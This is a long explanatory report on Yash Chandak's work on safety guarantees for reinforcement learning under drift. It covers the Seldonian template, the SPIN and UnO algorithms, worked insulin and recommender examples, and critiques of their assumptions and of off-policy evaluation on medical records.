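# What Yash Chandak's guarantees offer and lack for safe reinforcement learning in deployment

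## What Chandak's guarantees promise

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Researchers have proposed it for setting insulin doses, improving tutoring programs and recommending products. These settings usually already have a decision rule that works tolerably well, such as a doctor's prescription or last year's recommender. A new rule may do better, or it may hurt people. The hospital, school or shop must use only records of what happened under the old rule to decide whether to switch. Yash Chandak, a computer scientist, has worked with co-authors on statistical methods for that decision, especially when patients, students or customers change while the records are being collected.

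Chandak took his doctorate in 2022 at the University of Massachusetts Amherst under Philip Thomas, whose group presents its research under the heading "AI Safety". He then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University with Emma Brunskill, who had sat on his thesis committee, and in 2024 he joined Cohere, a company that builds language models. dblp's *Yash Chandak*, a bibliography that runs to October 2024, lists a series of papers on safety and on learning from past data, followed by two from 2024 on "aligning" language models, which here means tuning a model toward outputs that score well. In April 2025 he and many co-authors published *Command A* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2025), Cohere's report on a language model for businesses. He has given no known talk or interview on AI risk, so this report takes his aims from his papers.

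Chandak (2022) states those aims most fully in his thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems*. He asks how to build decision-making systems with safety guarantees when their environment is changing, and describes his answers as first steps. The thesis includes SPIN, an algorithm for updating policies safely when the environment changes smoothly, and OPEN, a method for cases where the system's own decisions cause some of the change. UnO, a 2021 estimator that bounds the whole range of outcomes, appeared separately.

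### Judging a policy nobody has tried

A person with type 1 diabetes injects insulin before a meal. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar (hypoglycemia), and too little leaves blood sugar high. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, which here means the probability of each dose given the current blood sugar and the meal ahead. Each day is an episode. Rewards through the day are higher the closer blood sugar stays to its ideal level, and their total, usually with later rewards discounted a little, is the *return*. A policy's performance, written J(π), is its expected return, the average over all the days it might produce.

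The *behavior policy* is the policy that chose the doses in the records. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating from those records how another policy would perform. This is difficult because the records contain the outcomes of doses the patient took in the proportions the behavior policy chose, and the new policy would choose doses in different proportions.

Importance sampling reweights the records to match how often the new policy would choose each action. Suppose there is a single decision between two doses. The behavior policy gave the larger dose with probability 0.5, and the new policy would give it with probability 0.9. Days with the larger dose would be 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as common under the new policy, so the analyst gives each of them a weight of 1.8. Days with the smaller dose get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the larger dose brings an average return of 10 and the smaller one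 4, the plain average of the records is 7. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 = 9.4, which is what the new policy would earn on average (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4), although nobody has run it.

When an episode contains several decisions, the weights multiply. Chandak uses a version that weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that moment. For one episode the estimate is

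Ĵ(π) = Σₜ [ π(a₀|o₀)/β(a₀|o₀) × … × π(aₜ|oₜ)/β(aₜ|oₜ) ] γᵗ Rₜ

where π is the new policy, β the behavior policy, o what the program observed, a the action it took, R the reward and γ the discount. Three meals with a ratio of 1.8 each give a weight of about 5.8, so one day's evening reward counts almost six times. Three meals with a ratio of 0.2 give 0.008, and that reward all but vanishes. The estimate stays right on average, but it can swing a good deal from one set of records to the next.

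The method also requires records of the probability with which the behavior policy chose each action. Dosing software can log these probabilities, but a doctor's chart does not contain them. The behavior policy must also have had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take, because reweighting the records cannot estimate the effect of a dose that nobody gave.

### The Seldonian template

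An estimate of 9.4 against 7 is not enough to decide whether to switch, because a different month of records would have given a different estimate. To get from an estimate to a decision, Chandak uses a framework from his adviser's group. In a 2019 *Science* paper, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues called algorithms that fit the framework "Seldonian", after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

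Their complaint was about the usual way of preventing harm, which is to add a penalty for it to the quantity that the algorithm maximizes. Somebody then has to work out how large the penalty should be, and an algorithm with limited data may return a harmful solution anyway. Thomas and colleagues put the requirement on the algorithm itself. It has to satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α

Here D is the data, a(D) is the solution that the algorithm a returns, g is a measure of undesirable behavior that the user chooses, and α is the largest probability of failure that the user will accept. For insulin, g can be the average amount of low blood sugar under the new policy minus the average under the old one, so a positive value means the new policy increased low blood sugar. Only the data is random, so if a great many users each collected fresh data and ran the algorithm, no more than a share α of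 them should get a solution whose behavior is undesirable by their own measure.

Seldonian algorithms usually meet the requirement as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Search the first part for a candidate that looks good and seems likely to pass the test to come.
3. Test that one candidate on the second part, using a standard statistical tool such as Student's t-test or Hoeffding's inequality to put a confidence bound on g.
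4. Return the candidate if the bound is acceptable. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", which for a treatment policy means keeping the old one.

Chandak keeps the two parts of the data separate because of a problem statisticians call multiple comparisons. If the search and the test used the same data, the search might consider 1,000 candidate policies, none of them better than the old one, with a test that wrongly passes 5% of such policies. About 50 would pass by luck, and a search for the best-looking candidate would pick one of the luckiest. When a candidate is chosen using only one part, chance patterns in the other part can't influence the choice. The drawback is that neither the search nor the test has all the data.

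"No Solution Found" is a normal result, for example when a user asks for something impossible or for very high confidence from very few records. The designers could not require certainty because, as Thomas's group points out on UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* page, an algorithm that had to be certain of doing no harm would never act.

Thomas and colleagues tested the template on insulin dosing in a detailed simulator of human metabolism, over 200 trials. They compared it with a conventional algorithm whose reward already penalized low blood sugar. The conventional algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm did not do so in any trial, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of simulated data. Thomas and colleagues present this as a proof of principle and say that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.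 They class the dosing algorithm as "quasi-Seldonian", meaning that it relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that an average of finitely many returns follows a bell curve exactly.

A second experiment, with real records from 43,303 students in Brazil, shows how freely the user can choose g. Standard methods for predicting university grades from entrance exams tended to overrate men and underrate women, with a gap of about 0.3 grade points. The experimenters defined any gap above 0.05 as unacceptable, and the Seldonian versions stayed within that limit.

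Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh used this pattern in 2015, before it had its name, for what they called high-confidence policy improvement. *SNPL* (2025) describes a version for several outcomes at once, which returns to the baseline policy if the lower bound on any protected outcome falls below zero. *StepCOPS* (2026) uses a similar split to choose among language-model policies. It uses one part of the data to propose a floor for each candidate's poorer results and the other to test that floor, and it abstains if no certified floor is high enough.

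### A narrow meaning of "safe"

"Safe" has many meanings in this literature, and Chandak picks one and keeps to it. An algorithm is safe if it guarantees, with high confidence, that it will change the current policy only when the change would increase expected return in the future. In symbols he asks slightly less, namely that the new policy be no worse:

Pr( J(alg(D), k + δ) ≥ J(π-safe, k + δ) ) ≥ 1 − α

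Episode k is the most recent episode, and episode k + δ comes δ episodes later. The algorithm returns the policy alg(D), and π-safe is the baseline policy, for example the treatment a doctor first prescribed. The method assumes that the baseline is acceptable and does not check it.

The guarantee concerns an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still produce some very bad days. It is also relative to the baseline. If a patient's health is declining under every possible treatment, a new policy may count as safe and still give worse days than the patient had last year. An algorithm that always returned the baseline would also satisfy the guarantee, so experiments in this field have to report how often an algorithm found an improvement as well as how often it did harm.

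The definition is also narrower than the one in the Seldonian framework, where Thomas and colleagues let the user define undesirable behavior separately from the reward. They noted that earlier methods covered only one kind of harm, a fall in the primary objective, and so do not suit problems where the harm and the objective differ. Chandak's definition has the same limitation. An insulin policy that corrects a lot of mildly high blood sugar but causes a few more dangerous lows could raise the expected return, depending on how the reward weights them, and would then satisfy the definition. Any protection for the patient therefore has to be built into the reward.

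Chandak also inherits limits from Thomas and colleagues, who state that their framework does not address harms the user never thought of or the problem of giving machines "a notion of morality or human-like values". They aimed to give people who can already recognize a bad outcome a reliable way to rule it out.

### Why earlier tests needed a fixed world

Chandak adds the future episode, k + δ. Earlier tests did not need it because they relied on *stationarity*, which means that the same decision in the same situation always leads to the same distribution of consequences. If that holds, last year's days and next year's days come from the same distribution, and an average over the past is a fair estimate of the future.

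Without it, a test can reach a wrong conclusion that more data will not correct. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that importance sampling estimates a new policy's return at 12, 10, 8 and 6 in four successive quarters, while the old policy earns a steady 8. The new policy averages 9, so a test that pools the four quarters will favor it. But if the trend continues, the new policy will earn only 4 in the next quarter. Collecting more records in each quarter would only narrow the confidence interval around 9, making the hospital more confident in the wrong choice.

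Chandak and four co-authors concluded from their experiments in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) that slow changes can be more deceptive than fast ones, and can make tests that ignore them more likely to approve an unsafe policy.

Drift of this kind, which the papers call non-stationarity, is normal in the applications Chandak has in mind. A patient's response to insulin changes with age. Across a population of patients, hospitals change too, and public health shifts partly because of the treatments previously available. A student's behavior changes over a course, and a customer's interests change with the seasons. The common practice of treating each day as a separate episode is also doubtful for diabetes, since today's blood sugar depends on yesterday's insulin.

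Chandak accepts that the problem can be described without drift, by treating age, or the rate at which a body absorbs glucose, as a hidden variable. Reinforcement learning has long had models with hidden variables, but he denies that using one solves the problem. The methods for finding a good policy in these models need either fresh episodes that start from the same distribution or a process that settles into a stable pattern. A patient never returns to an earlier age, so neither is available, and observing every hidden variable would not change that. This seems right, and it explains why he does not model the patient and instead works with the sequence of a policy's estimated returns over time.

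He also distinguishes external drift, such as seasonal changes in taste, from *action-dependent drift*, which the system's own past decisions help to cause. On a social media platform, users' partisan leanings change in response to both political events and the posts the platform has already recommended to them. The thesis develops its safety guarantee only for external drift.

Even there, the guarantee requires both data and an assumption about how the past constrains the future, and it is only as reliable as that assumption. If the world could change in any way, a policy's next return could be anything between the worst and best possible outcomes, whatever the records contain.

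## The case for testing a policy against its forecast performance

Chandak designed the SPIN algorithm to meet his definition of safety under drift, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − α, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline policy in a future episode. If a policy will run for several episodes before the next review, SPIN compares average performance over all of them. Either guarantee holds only if there is some limit on how the world may change, and the most natural limit is too weak.

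### Why slow change in the world is not enough

Earlier work usually assumed that the environment changes only a little between episodes, a condition called Lipschitz smoothness. Let εP be the largest change in the probabilities of what happens next after an action, summed over all the possible next situations. Let εR be the largest change in the expected reward. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* contains a proof that any policy's performance then changes by at most L per episode, where

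L = γ Rmax εP / (1 − γ)² + εR / (1 − γ)

and Rmax is the largest size of a single reward.

If γ = 0.99, Rmax = 1, εP = 0.001 and εR = 0, returns lie between −100 and 100, and L is 9.9. After about 20 episodes, the bound allows a change of 198 out of a possible 200, so it rules out almost nothing.

A cleverer proof would not tighten the bound much. The paper's example that reaches the bound exactly uses γ = 0, where the troublesome first term vanishes, but long episodes can come close too. Suppose a patient earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 100. Now add a 1 in 2,000 chance at each step of falling into a permanent bad state, where every reward is −1. That takes 0.0005 of probability from one outcome and adds it to another, so εP is 0.001. The return falls to about 90.6, because the patient faces the small new risk at every step and its effects last.

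Chandak and his co-authors therefore make their assumption about performance itself. For every policy π they assume that

J(π, Mᵢ) = φ(i)w + ξᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the environment in episode i, φ(i) is a list of fixed functions of the episode number, and w is a set of weights on those functions. The noise ξᵢ averages zero and is independent across episodes. SPIN uses a Fourier basis for φ, made up of a constant and several sine and cosine waves. Weighted sums of these can trace many smooth curves. The weights can differ between policies, and some episodes can be noisier than others. Tests that ignore drift are the special case in which φ contains only the constant, so the fitted trend is flat.

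This is plausible for the effect of a treatment, a shopper's interests or the friction in a robot's motor, which rarely change abruptly between episodes. It also spares the user from modeling the patient or the market. An earlier method for safe lifelong learning, by Haitham Bou Ammar and colleagues, required the user to know in advance which policies were safe.

Still, the assumption is stronger than smoothness. The same weights must hold from the first episode through to the future one, so the curve's past must determine its future. Since the number of waves is fixed while the record keeps growing, performance must follow some lasting pattern, such as a seasonal cycle. Chandak and his co-authors acknowledge this and suggest that users run a goodness-of-fit test first. Such a test can rule out a curve that fits past performance badly, but not a future change in the pattern. Chandak's blog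 post of the same name as the paper, *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, leaves open what smooth performance would imply about the environment's own dynamics. Without an answer, a doctor who knows how a patient's body is changing can't easily tell whether the assumption holds.

### How SPIN decides

SPIN keeps the Seldonian separation between searching and testing. One round goes as follows:

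1. Run the current policy for a few episodes and divide the new records between a search set and a test set.
2. For any policy under consideration, use importance sampling to estimate what it would have earned in each past episode.
3. Fit the curve to those estimates by least squares and extend it into the future.
4. Put a confidence interval around the forecast.
5. Using the search set, pick the candidate policy with the highest lower bound. Using the test set, switch to it only if its lower bound is above the baseline policy's upper bound. Otherwise run the baseline.

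The baseline also needs its own forecast because drift affects it too. Each of the two bounds may fail with probability α/2, so the chance that at least one fails is at most α.

Here is an invented example that forecasts with a straight line instead of waves. Suppose the estimates for four quarters are 7, 10, 9 and 12. Their average is 9.5, but the best-fitting line rises by 1.4 each quarter and reaches 13 in the fifth. This forecast is a weighted sum of the four estimates, with weights of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The first weight is negative because a higher first estimate would make the line less steep and lower the forecast.

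A forecast is less precise than a plain average. If every quarter is equally noisy, the standard error of this forecast (the typical size of its random error) is about 2.4 times that of the average. For a straight-line forecast, the ratio stays near 2 even when the record is long. Approving a switch therefore takes stronger evidence when the test allows for drift.

SPIN has only one history to work from, so it measures the forecast's uncertainty with the *wild bootstrap*, a technique from econometrics that makes up alternative histories. In the example, the estimates miss the line by −0.4, 1.2, −1.2 and 0.4. SPIN randomly decides whether to reverse the sign of each error, as if by tossing a coin, then adds the errors back to the line and fits a new line. Reversing the middle two gives quarters of 7, 7.6, 11.4 and 12, and a forecast of 14.2. Reversing the first and last gives 7.8, 10, 9 and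 11.2, and a forecast of 11.8. SPIN repeats this 500 times for the safety test. Each time it divides the change in the forecast by the new fit's standard error, and the spread of those ratios determines the interval.

The method keeps the size of each error with its own episode. This matters because the behavior policy may have changed over time, making importance sampling much noisier in some episodes than in others. The usual alternatives fit the problem less well. Student's t-test assumes normally distributed noise of constant size, shuffling errors among episodes also assumes constant size, and resampling blocks of episodes assumes no drift.

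Importance sampling tends to produce many small estimates and a few huge ones, while coin tosses make the noise symmetric. This mismatch alone can make the interval wrong when the record is short. The paper's coverage theorem guarantees only that the probability that the interval contains the true performance approaches 1 − α as the number of past episodes grows without limit. It requires the assumed curve to be right, the episodes to be independent, and the behavior policy to give every action some minimum probability. SPIN's search helps with the last condition by giving policies a bonus for staying partly random, since today's policy produces the records for tomorrow's test.

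### Results in simulation

Chandak and his co-authors tested SPIN in two simulated settings. In the first, a recommender served a user whose interest in each product rose and fell seasonally. The second used an open-source version of an FDA-approved diabetes simulator, in which the patient's insulin sensitivity and glucose absorption oscillated between two known settings. The policy chose two numbers in a standard formula for the insulin dose before a meal. In both settings, the baseline policy was close to the best one for the first episode.

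The target was 95% safety. The experimenters ran each algorithm with 1,000 combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that a user has to choose, at each speed of drift. They ran each combination ten times for the recommender and once for the slower diabetes simulator. They reported averages over all the combinations because the best one would show what an algorithm can do, not what a user is likely to get. These are the results for the recommender:

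| | No drift | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe choices, SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Unsafe choices, test that ignores drift | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Unsafe choices, forecast but no test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Gain over baseline, SPIN | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Gain over baseline, test that ignores drift | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
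| Gain over baseline, forecast but no test | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The older test did worst when drift was slowest, because slow drift leaves its confidence intervals narrow around an average that is already out of date. Fast drift makes rewards fluctuate more, which widens the intervals, so there is seldom enough evidence to switch and the test usually keeps the baseline. It became safer as drift sped up mainly because it switched less often, and its gains also shrank.

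Under drift, SPIN was safer than the older test and gained more than twice as much at every speed. In the diabetes simulator the two gained about the same, but only SPIN kept its unsafe choices near 5%. The final test provided most of the protection. When the experimenters replaced SPIN's cautious search with one that picked the best average forecast, unsafe choices at speed 3 rose only to 7.1%, whereas without the test they reached 38.6%.

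SPIN missed its target at speeds 2 and 3. Chandak and his co-authors fairly describe the rates as near 5%, but with 10,000 runs at each speed, chance is unlikely to explain the excess. The rates also understate the risk of switching, because every decision to keep the baseline counts as safe. If SPIN had switched half the time, for example, a rate of 6.6% would mean that about 13% of its switches were bad.

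The recommender was a favorable setting in one respect, because a Fourier basis fits seasonal cycles well. The experimenters partly made up for this by varying the number of waves, so some versions of SPIN could not match the trend exactly. In the diabetes simulator, nobody knows the exact shape of the trend. Both settings are simulations, and according to the paper, their drift may not resemble what happens to real patients or customers.

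When there was no drift, both tests avoided unsafe choices entirely, but SPIN gained 0.62 and the older test 0.85, so allowing for drift gave up about a quarter of the improvement. Chandak argues in his thesis that there is "little reason not to use" the method if drift is possible, because its guarantee also covers a stable world. The smaller gain in his own table suggests one reason not to use it, although someone who expects even slow drift should probably accept that loss.

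Some of the caution may be avoidable, because requiring two separate intervals not to overlap is usually stricter than testing the difference between the policies directly. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) tests the difference, using a lower bound on the improvement over the baseline. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, its method wrongly approved a policy at most 5% of the time. However, the bound does not account for changes in a policy's value over time, so using it under drift would still require a forecast.

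### When the forecast is wrong

Chandak's later work raises doubts about the Fourier trend. In his thesis, he used a related forecaster, which also fits Fourier curves, to predict 200 episodes from records of the previous 2,000. With too few waves it missed the trend, and with too many it fitted the noise and extrapolated poorly. His newer method, OPEN, predicts each episode's performance from the ones before it. OPEN was consistently more accurate in the simulations where outside forces caused all the drift, which is the case SPIN is built for.

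This counts against SPIN, but not decisively. In its experiments, SPIN forecast only two to eight episodes ahead and refitted its curve after every batch, which limited the error a poor curve could cause. Chandak also judged OPEN by its forecasting error, but a safety test needs a reliable interval as well. In the SPIN paper, he and his co-authors had already suggested combining this kind of forecast with a matching version of the wild bootstrap.

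Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, make a similar criticism of the forecasting method SPIN builds on. They argue that the episode number alone carries too little information about the future, and that the resulting forecasts are substantially biased. Their alternative uses calendar features chosen by the user, such as weekdays, seasons or holidays. To predict a policy's value next December, it gives extra weight to records from earlier Decembers and uses a model of rewards to correct for other changes.

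Shimizu and colleagues prove that the remaining bias depends on how much rewards differ, in ways the model doesn't capture, between dates that share a feature. If this December is unlike earlier ones in a way the model misses, the forecast will be wrong. This is still an assumption about how the past resembles the future, but a shop manager can judge it more easily than the assumption of a sum of waves. The method covers single decisions, not sequences of them, and Shimizu and colleagues measure its accuracy by mean squared error. It could improve SPIN's forecast, but SPIN would still need an interval around that forecast.

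Sudden jumps in performance are a more serious problem. Chandak and his co-authors say that SPIN is not guaranteed to be safe when they occur, for example after a robot is damaged or gets new sensors. They suggest borrowing jump-detection methods from time-series statistics. Those methods help once a jump has appeared in the records, but past performance may contain no warning of one. In his thesis, Chandak gives the example of a motor that can wear out for months with no effect on performance until the day it fails.

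*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) includes a version of its algorithm for such change points. If the new conditions may differ from the old, the algorithm first observes the new ones for a set period and reweights older records to match. It also alternates between trying new decisions and running the standard of care, so that some of its records stay current. The algorithm does not predict the break, but it makes recovery more orderly in exchange for time spent on the old treatment.

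### One error rate, many updates

The α in SPIN's guarantee applies to a single update. A hospital that revises its policy every week makes about 50 updates a year. If each one independently carried the full 5% risk, the hospital would average two or three bad updates a year, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

The true figure could be lower, because many rounds end with the baseline still in place. The updates are also not independent, since SPIN reuses old test data in later tests. If that data happens to favor a certain kind of policy, several bad candidates can pass. Chandak and his co-authors reply that using fresh data every time would be wasteful, and that the error from reuse can be negligible compared with the error from ignoring drift. Their results only partly support this: SPIN's total error was much smaller than the older test's, but they did not run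 a version with fresh data, so it is unknown how much of the excess over 5% came from reuse.

In SPIN's published pseudocode, every candidate has to beat the original baseline policy, and SPIN goes back to that baseline whenever a candidate fails. This limits the damage from a bad update, because the update does not lower the standard for the next one.

The simplest remedy is to divide the risk among the updates. Keeping the total for 50 updates at 5% would leave 0.1% for each. If the forecast errors followed a bell curve, each of SPIN's bounds would then be 3.29 standard errors from the forecast instead of 1.96. Restoring the bounds to their original width would take about 2.8 times as much data, so the algorithm would switch less often.

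Statisticians have since developed a more efficient remedy, the *confidence sequence*. This is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, that all contain their true values at once with a chosen probability. An analyst can therefore check the results as often as she likes and stop at any time. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) demonstrates this on six policies with 5,000 simulated observations, where the procedure discarded the clearly worse policies early and eventually identified the best one. The policies' true values stayed fixed in that example. However, *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) recounts that by 2024 Waudby-Smith and colleagues had built confidence sequences for policies whose values vary over time, in problems with one decision per episode. These methods solve the problem of repeated looks at the data, but they use only past data, so a claim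 about next month still needs an assumption like SPIN's.

Researchers still cite SPIN, as in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026). *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies similar ideas to AI agents that edit their own prompts and tools. Each edit must pass a test that remains valid when results are checked repeatedly, and all edits share one fixed error budget. One controller, which decides on changes to the software around the language model, adds a check for drift that Sengupta credits to Chandak's 2020 work. Sengupta left that controller out of the live trials on software problems because it took too long to run, so the trials do not show how well the check works.

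## The case for bounding the whole range of outcomes, and the data it takes

Suppose a clinic scores each day of insulin treatment from 0 to 100. Every day scores 72 under one policy, while under another, nine days in ten score 80 and the tenth scores 0 because the patient has severely low blood sugar. Both policies average 72, so a test of expected return, such as SPIN's, cannot distinguish them.

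*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return in the worst given fraction of episodes. For the worst tenth of days, it is 72 under the first policy and 0 under the second. Other users may care more about the median, which a few extreme results barely affect, or about the variance. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) introduced UnO, a method that estimates and bounds all of these from data collected under another policy. Earlier off-policy methods for sequences of decisions could bound only the mean or the variance, one at a time.

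### From weighted days to a whole distribution

UnO starts with the share of episodes whose return is at or below some level ν. Statisticians call this share, as a function of ν, the cumulative distribution function. The estimate is

F̂(ν) = (1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢ · 1[Gᵢ ≤ ν]

where n is the number of recorded episodes, Gᵢ is the return of episode i, and the bracket equals 1 if that return is at or below ν and 0 otherwise. The weight ρᵢ is the episode's importance ratio, multiplied over all of its decisions.

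The weight works because the probability of an episode is the product of how likely the policy was to choose each action and how likely the patient's body was to respond as it did. The second factor is the same under both policies, so it cancels out of the ratio.

A new policy can make both good days and very bad days more common. In an invented example, a behavior policy chose evenly between two doses over ten days. The larger dose led to scores of 90, 85, 80, 80 and 20, and the smaller one to 70, 65, 60, 60 and 55, so one day in ten scored 30 or less. A new policy that gives the larger dose with probability 0.9 gives that day a weight of 1.8, which raises the estimated share of such days to 18%. The estimated share of days at or below 65 still falls from 50% to 26%.

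The estimate is right on average at every ν, and its largest error on the curve shrinks to zero as the number of records grows. In a small sample, the estimated share of days below some level may even exceed 100%. Unlike SPIN, UnO cannot weight each reward only by the decisions up to that moment, because a return is not complete until the episode ends.

### One band, many bounds

UnO picks a few returns as "key points" and computes a confidence interval for the share of episodes at or below each one. It divides the permitted failure rate among the intervals so that they all hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Because the cumulative share can't fall as ν rises, these intervals also bound the curve between key points. For example, if at most 40% of days score 60 or less, then at most 40% score 50 or less. Together, the bounds form a band that contains the whole true curve with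 at least the chosen probability. This guarantee holds for a finite set of records, whereas SPIN's holds only as the number of records approaches infinity.

Suppose the intervals are as follows:

| Return at or below | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 2% |
| 30 | 5% | 12% |
| 60 | 20% | 40% |

For the worst case, UnO takes the curve in the band that puts as many days as possible at low returns. On that curve, 2% of days score 0, 10% score 10, 28% score 30 and the remaining 60% score 60. The mean is 45.4, the median is 60, and the worst tenth averages 8. In the best case that the band allows, the mean is 90.5 and the worst tenth averages 45. The true mean and CVaR lie between these figures whenever the band contains the true curve. For the variance, UnO gets the upper bound from a curve that pushes days toward both extremes and the lower bound from one that pushes them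 toward the middle. The bounds need no extra allowance for multiple comparisons because they all come from the same band.

The bounds depend on where the key points lie. Without the point at 10, the band would allow 12% of days to score 0, and the lower bound on CVaR would be 0. Adding points makes the band finer but widens each interval, because each gets a smaller share of the failure rate. Chandak and colleagues therefore use 5% of the records to choose the points and the other 95% to compute the intervals.

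The user must also supply the lowest possible return, because the worst case assigns that return all the probability the band allows below the first key point. If the reward treats a coma as only slightly worse than a headache, the bound on CVaR will look reassuring because the reward understates the harm of a coma.

### Results in three simulators

Chandak and colleagues tested UnO on the diabetes simulator, a recommender and a gridworld (a simple navigation task in which the program had only partial information about its situation). They set the failure rate at 5% and ran 30 trials. UnO's bounds on the mean were competitive with those of a method designed only for the mean. Its variance bounds often needed about a tenth of the data required by Chandak's earlier variance method. The earlier method has to bound a term containing the square of an average weighted return, which magnifies the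 effect of large weights, while UnO never raises the weights to a higher power.

The bounds on CVaR, like those on the variance, narrowed more slowly than the bounds on the median, because few episodes fall in the tails. This limitation matters because the tail is the reason to look beyond the average. Chandak and colleagues also tried a bootstrap version, which resamples the recorded episodes to see how much the estimate varies. Its bounds were much tighter, but a hospital that chose them would give up guaranteed coverage.

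The test conditions also favored the method. The experimenters used about 95,000 episodes for the displayed distributions. An episode in the diabetes simulator is a day, so that many would take about 260 years to collect from one patient. They made the behavior policy by mixing the new policy with random choice. The mix was equal for the recommender and the diabetes task, so no single decision in those tasks could have an importance ratio above 2.

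### When the world shifts

UnO can also allow for a sudden change, such as moving a treatment from one population to another. The user supplies ε, an upper limit on how much the share of episodes with returns below any given level could change. UnO then widens the band by ε in both directions, which keeps the original coverage guarantee.

Widening the band can lower the bound on the tail much more than the bound on the mean. Suppose the worst tenth of returns averages at least 30 on the scale from 0 to 100, and ε is 0.05. The widened band allows an extra 5% of episodes to score 0. These make up half of the new worst tenth, and the previous worst 5% make up the rest. If the worst-case curve had put the entire worst tenth at exactly 30, the new bound is (0 + 30)/2 = 15, which is the highest it can be. If the curve had put half of the tenth at 10 and half at 50, the new bound is 5. An ε of 0.1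 always brings the tail bound to 0. The lower bound on the mean falls by at most 5 points when ε is 0.05.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that old records may contain no information about ε, so setting it requires knowledge from outside the data. A doctor might have some idea how much a new group of patients will differ, but "no more than 5% at any level of return" is a hard judgment to make. Still, the calculation shows how quickly protection against bad days disappears if the judgment is wrong.

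For gradual drift, UnO forecasts the share at each key point using the same fitted curves and wild bootstrap as SPIN, so the band is only approximate. Chandak and colleagues tested this on a recommender with 1,000 past episodes. Once users' interests began to change, the band that ignored drift did not contain the true future distribution. The forecast band was more accurate and grew wider as the changes sped up.

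### What a long sequence of decisions costs

Importance weights become more uneven with every decision, and uneven weights make an estimate less precise. A standard measure of this loss of precision is the *effective sample size*, which is roughly how many episodes collected under the new policy would give an equally precise estimate.

In the earlier example, the behavior policy chose evenly between two actions, and the new policy picks the first with probability 0.9. The ratio is 1.8 half the time and 0.2 half the time, so its average square is (3.24 + 0.04)/2 = 1.64. If the same choice recurs throughout the episode, the effective sample size is the number of episodes divided by 1.64 to the power of the number of decisions. The table shows the effective sample size for 100,000 episodes. Its last column uses a behavior policy that is half new policy and half random choice, as in UnO's experiments,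 which replaces 1.64 with 1.19.

| Decisions per episode | Even choice | Half new policy, half random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,000 | 84,000 |
| 5 | 8,400 | 42,000 |
| 10 | 710 | 17,500 |
| 20 | 5 | 3,100 |

When each episode has 20 decisions, a record of 100,000 episodes with evenly chosen actions is almost useless. Even 710 effective episodes are too few to rule out rare harm. If a disaster occurred in none of 710 ordinary episodes, a 95% bound still could not exclude a rate of about 1 in 240. Chandak and colleagues list the exponential growth in the data needed as one of UnO's limitations, and suggest that it may be unavoidable when the records do not capture everything that affects what happens next.

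The diabetes results therefore depend on how many decisions a day contains. In his thesis, Chandak describes each simulated day as 1,440 one-minute steps but does not state how often the policy sets the two numbers in the dosing formula, one of which adjusts for meal size and the other for current blood sugar. In the Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a UMass tutorial on a version of the same simulator, the program chooses both numbers once, at the start of each day. If UnO's experiments did the same, each day contained one decision, and their success shows little about treatments that a doctor revises ten or twenty times.

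### Who recorded the probabilities

Whenever a recommender displays an item, it can save the probability it gave that item. These saved probabilities protect against *confounding*, which occurs when an unrecorded factor affects both the action and the outcome.

In an invented hospital, half of the patients are sicker than their charts show, but the doctors can tell which ones. The doctors give a drug to 80% of the sicker patients, who survive 60% of the time with it and 50% without. They give it to 20% of the others, who survive 90% of the time with it and 80% without. The drug raises survival by 10 percentage points in both groups. But in the charts, 66% of treated patients survive, compared with 74% of untreated ones, because the doctors mainly treated the sicker group. More charts would make these estimates more precise without correcting the misleading comparison.

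If each chart also recorded the probability of treatment, 0.8 or 0.2, importance sampling would weight each treated patient by 1/0.8 or 1/0.2 and correctly estimate that treating everyone gives 75% survival. UnO needs only the probability of each decision, not the reasons behind it.

An analyst can estimate the missing probabilities from a real hospital's charts, but UnO's bounds are then no longer guaranteed, even if the charts contain everything the doctors knew. If the doctors knew something the charts leave out, the estimate may stay wrong no matter how much data there is. In his thesis, Chandak similarly warns that SPIN may approve unsafe policies more often when it uses estimated probabilities.

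### The dispute over medical records

This is central to the critics' case against off-policy evaluation in medicine. *Medical world models* (2026) describes offline clinical data as confounded by doctors' behavior, institutional practice and the selection of patients for treatment, and calls for prospective validation, meaning tests on new patients. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviews the field and concludes that a high score on historical data is not evidence that a policy will improve care. Most of the literature on acute care relies on one or two intensive-care databases.

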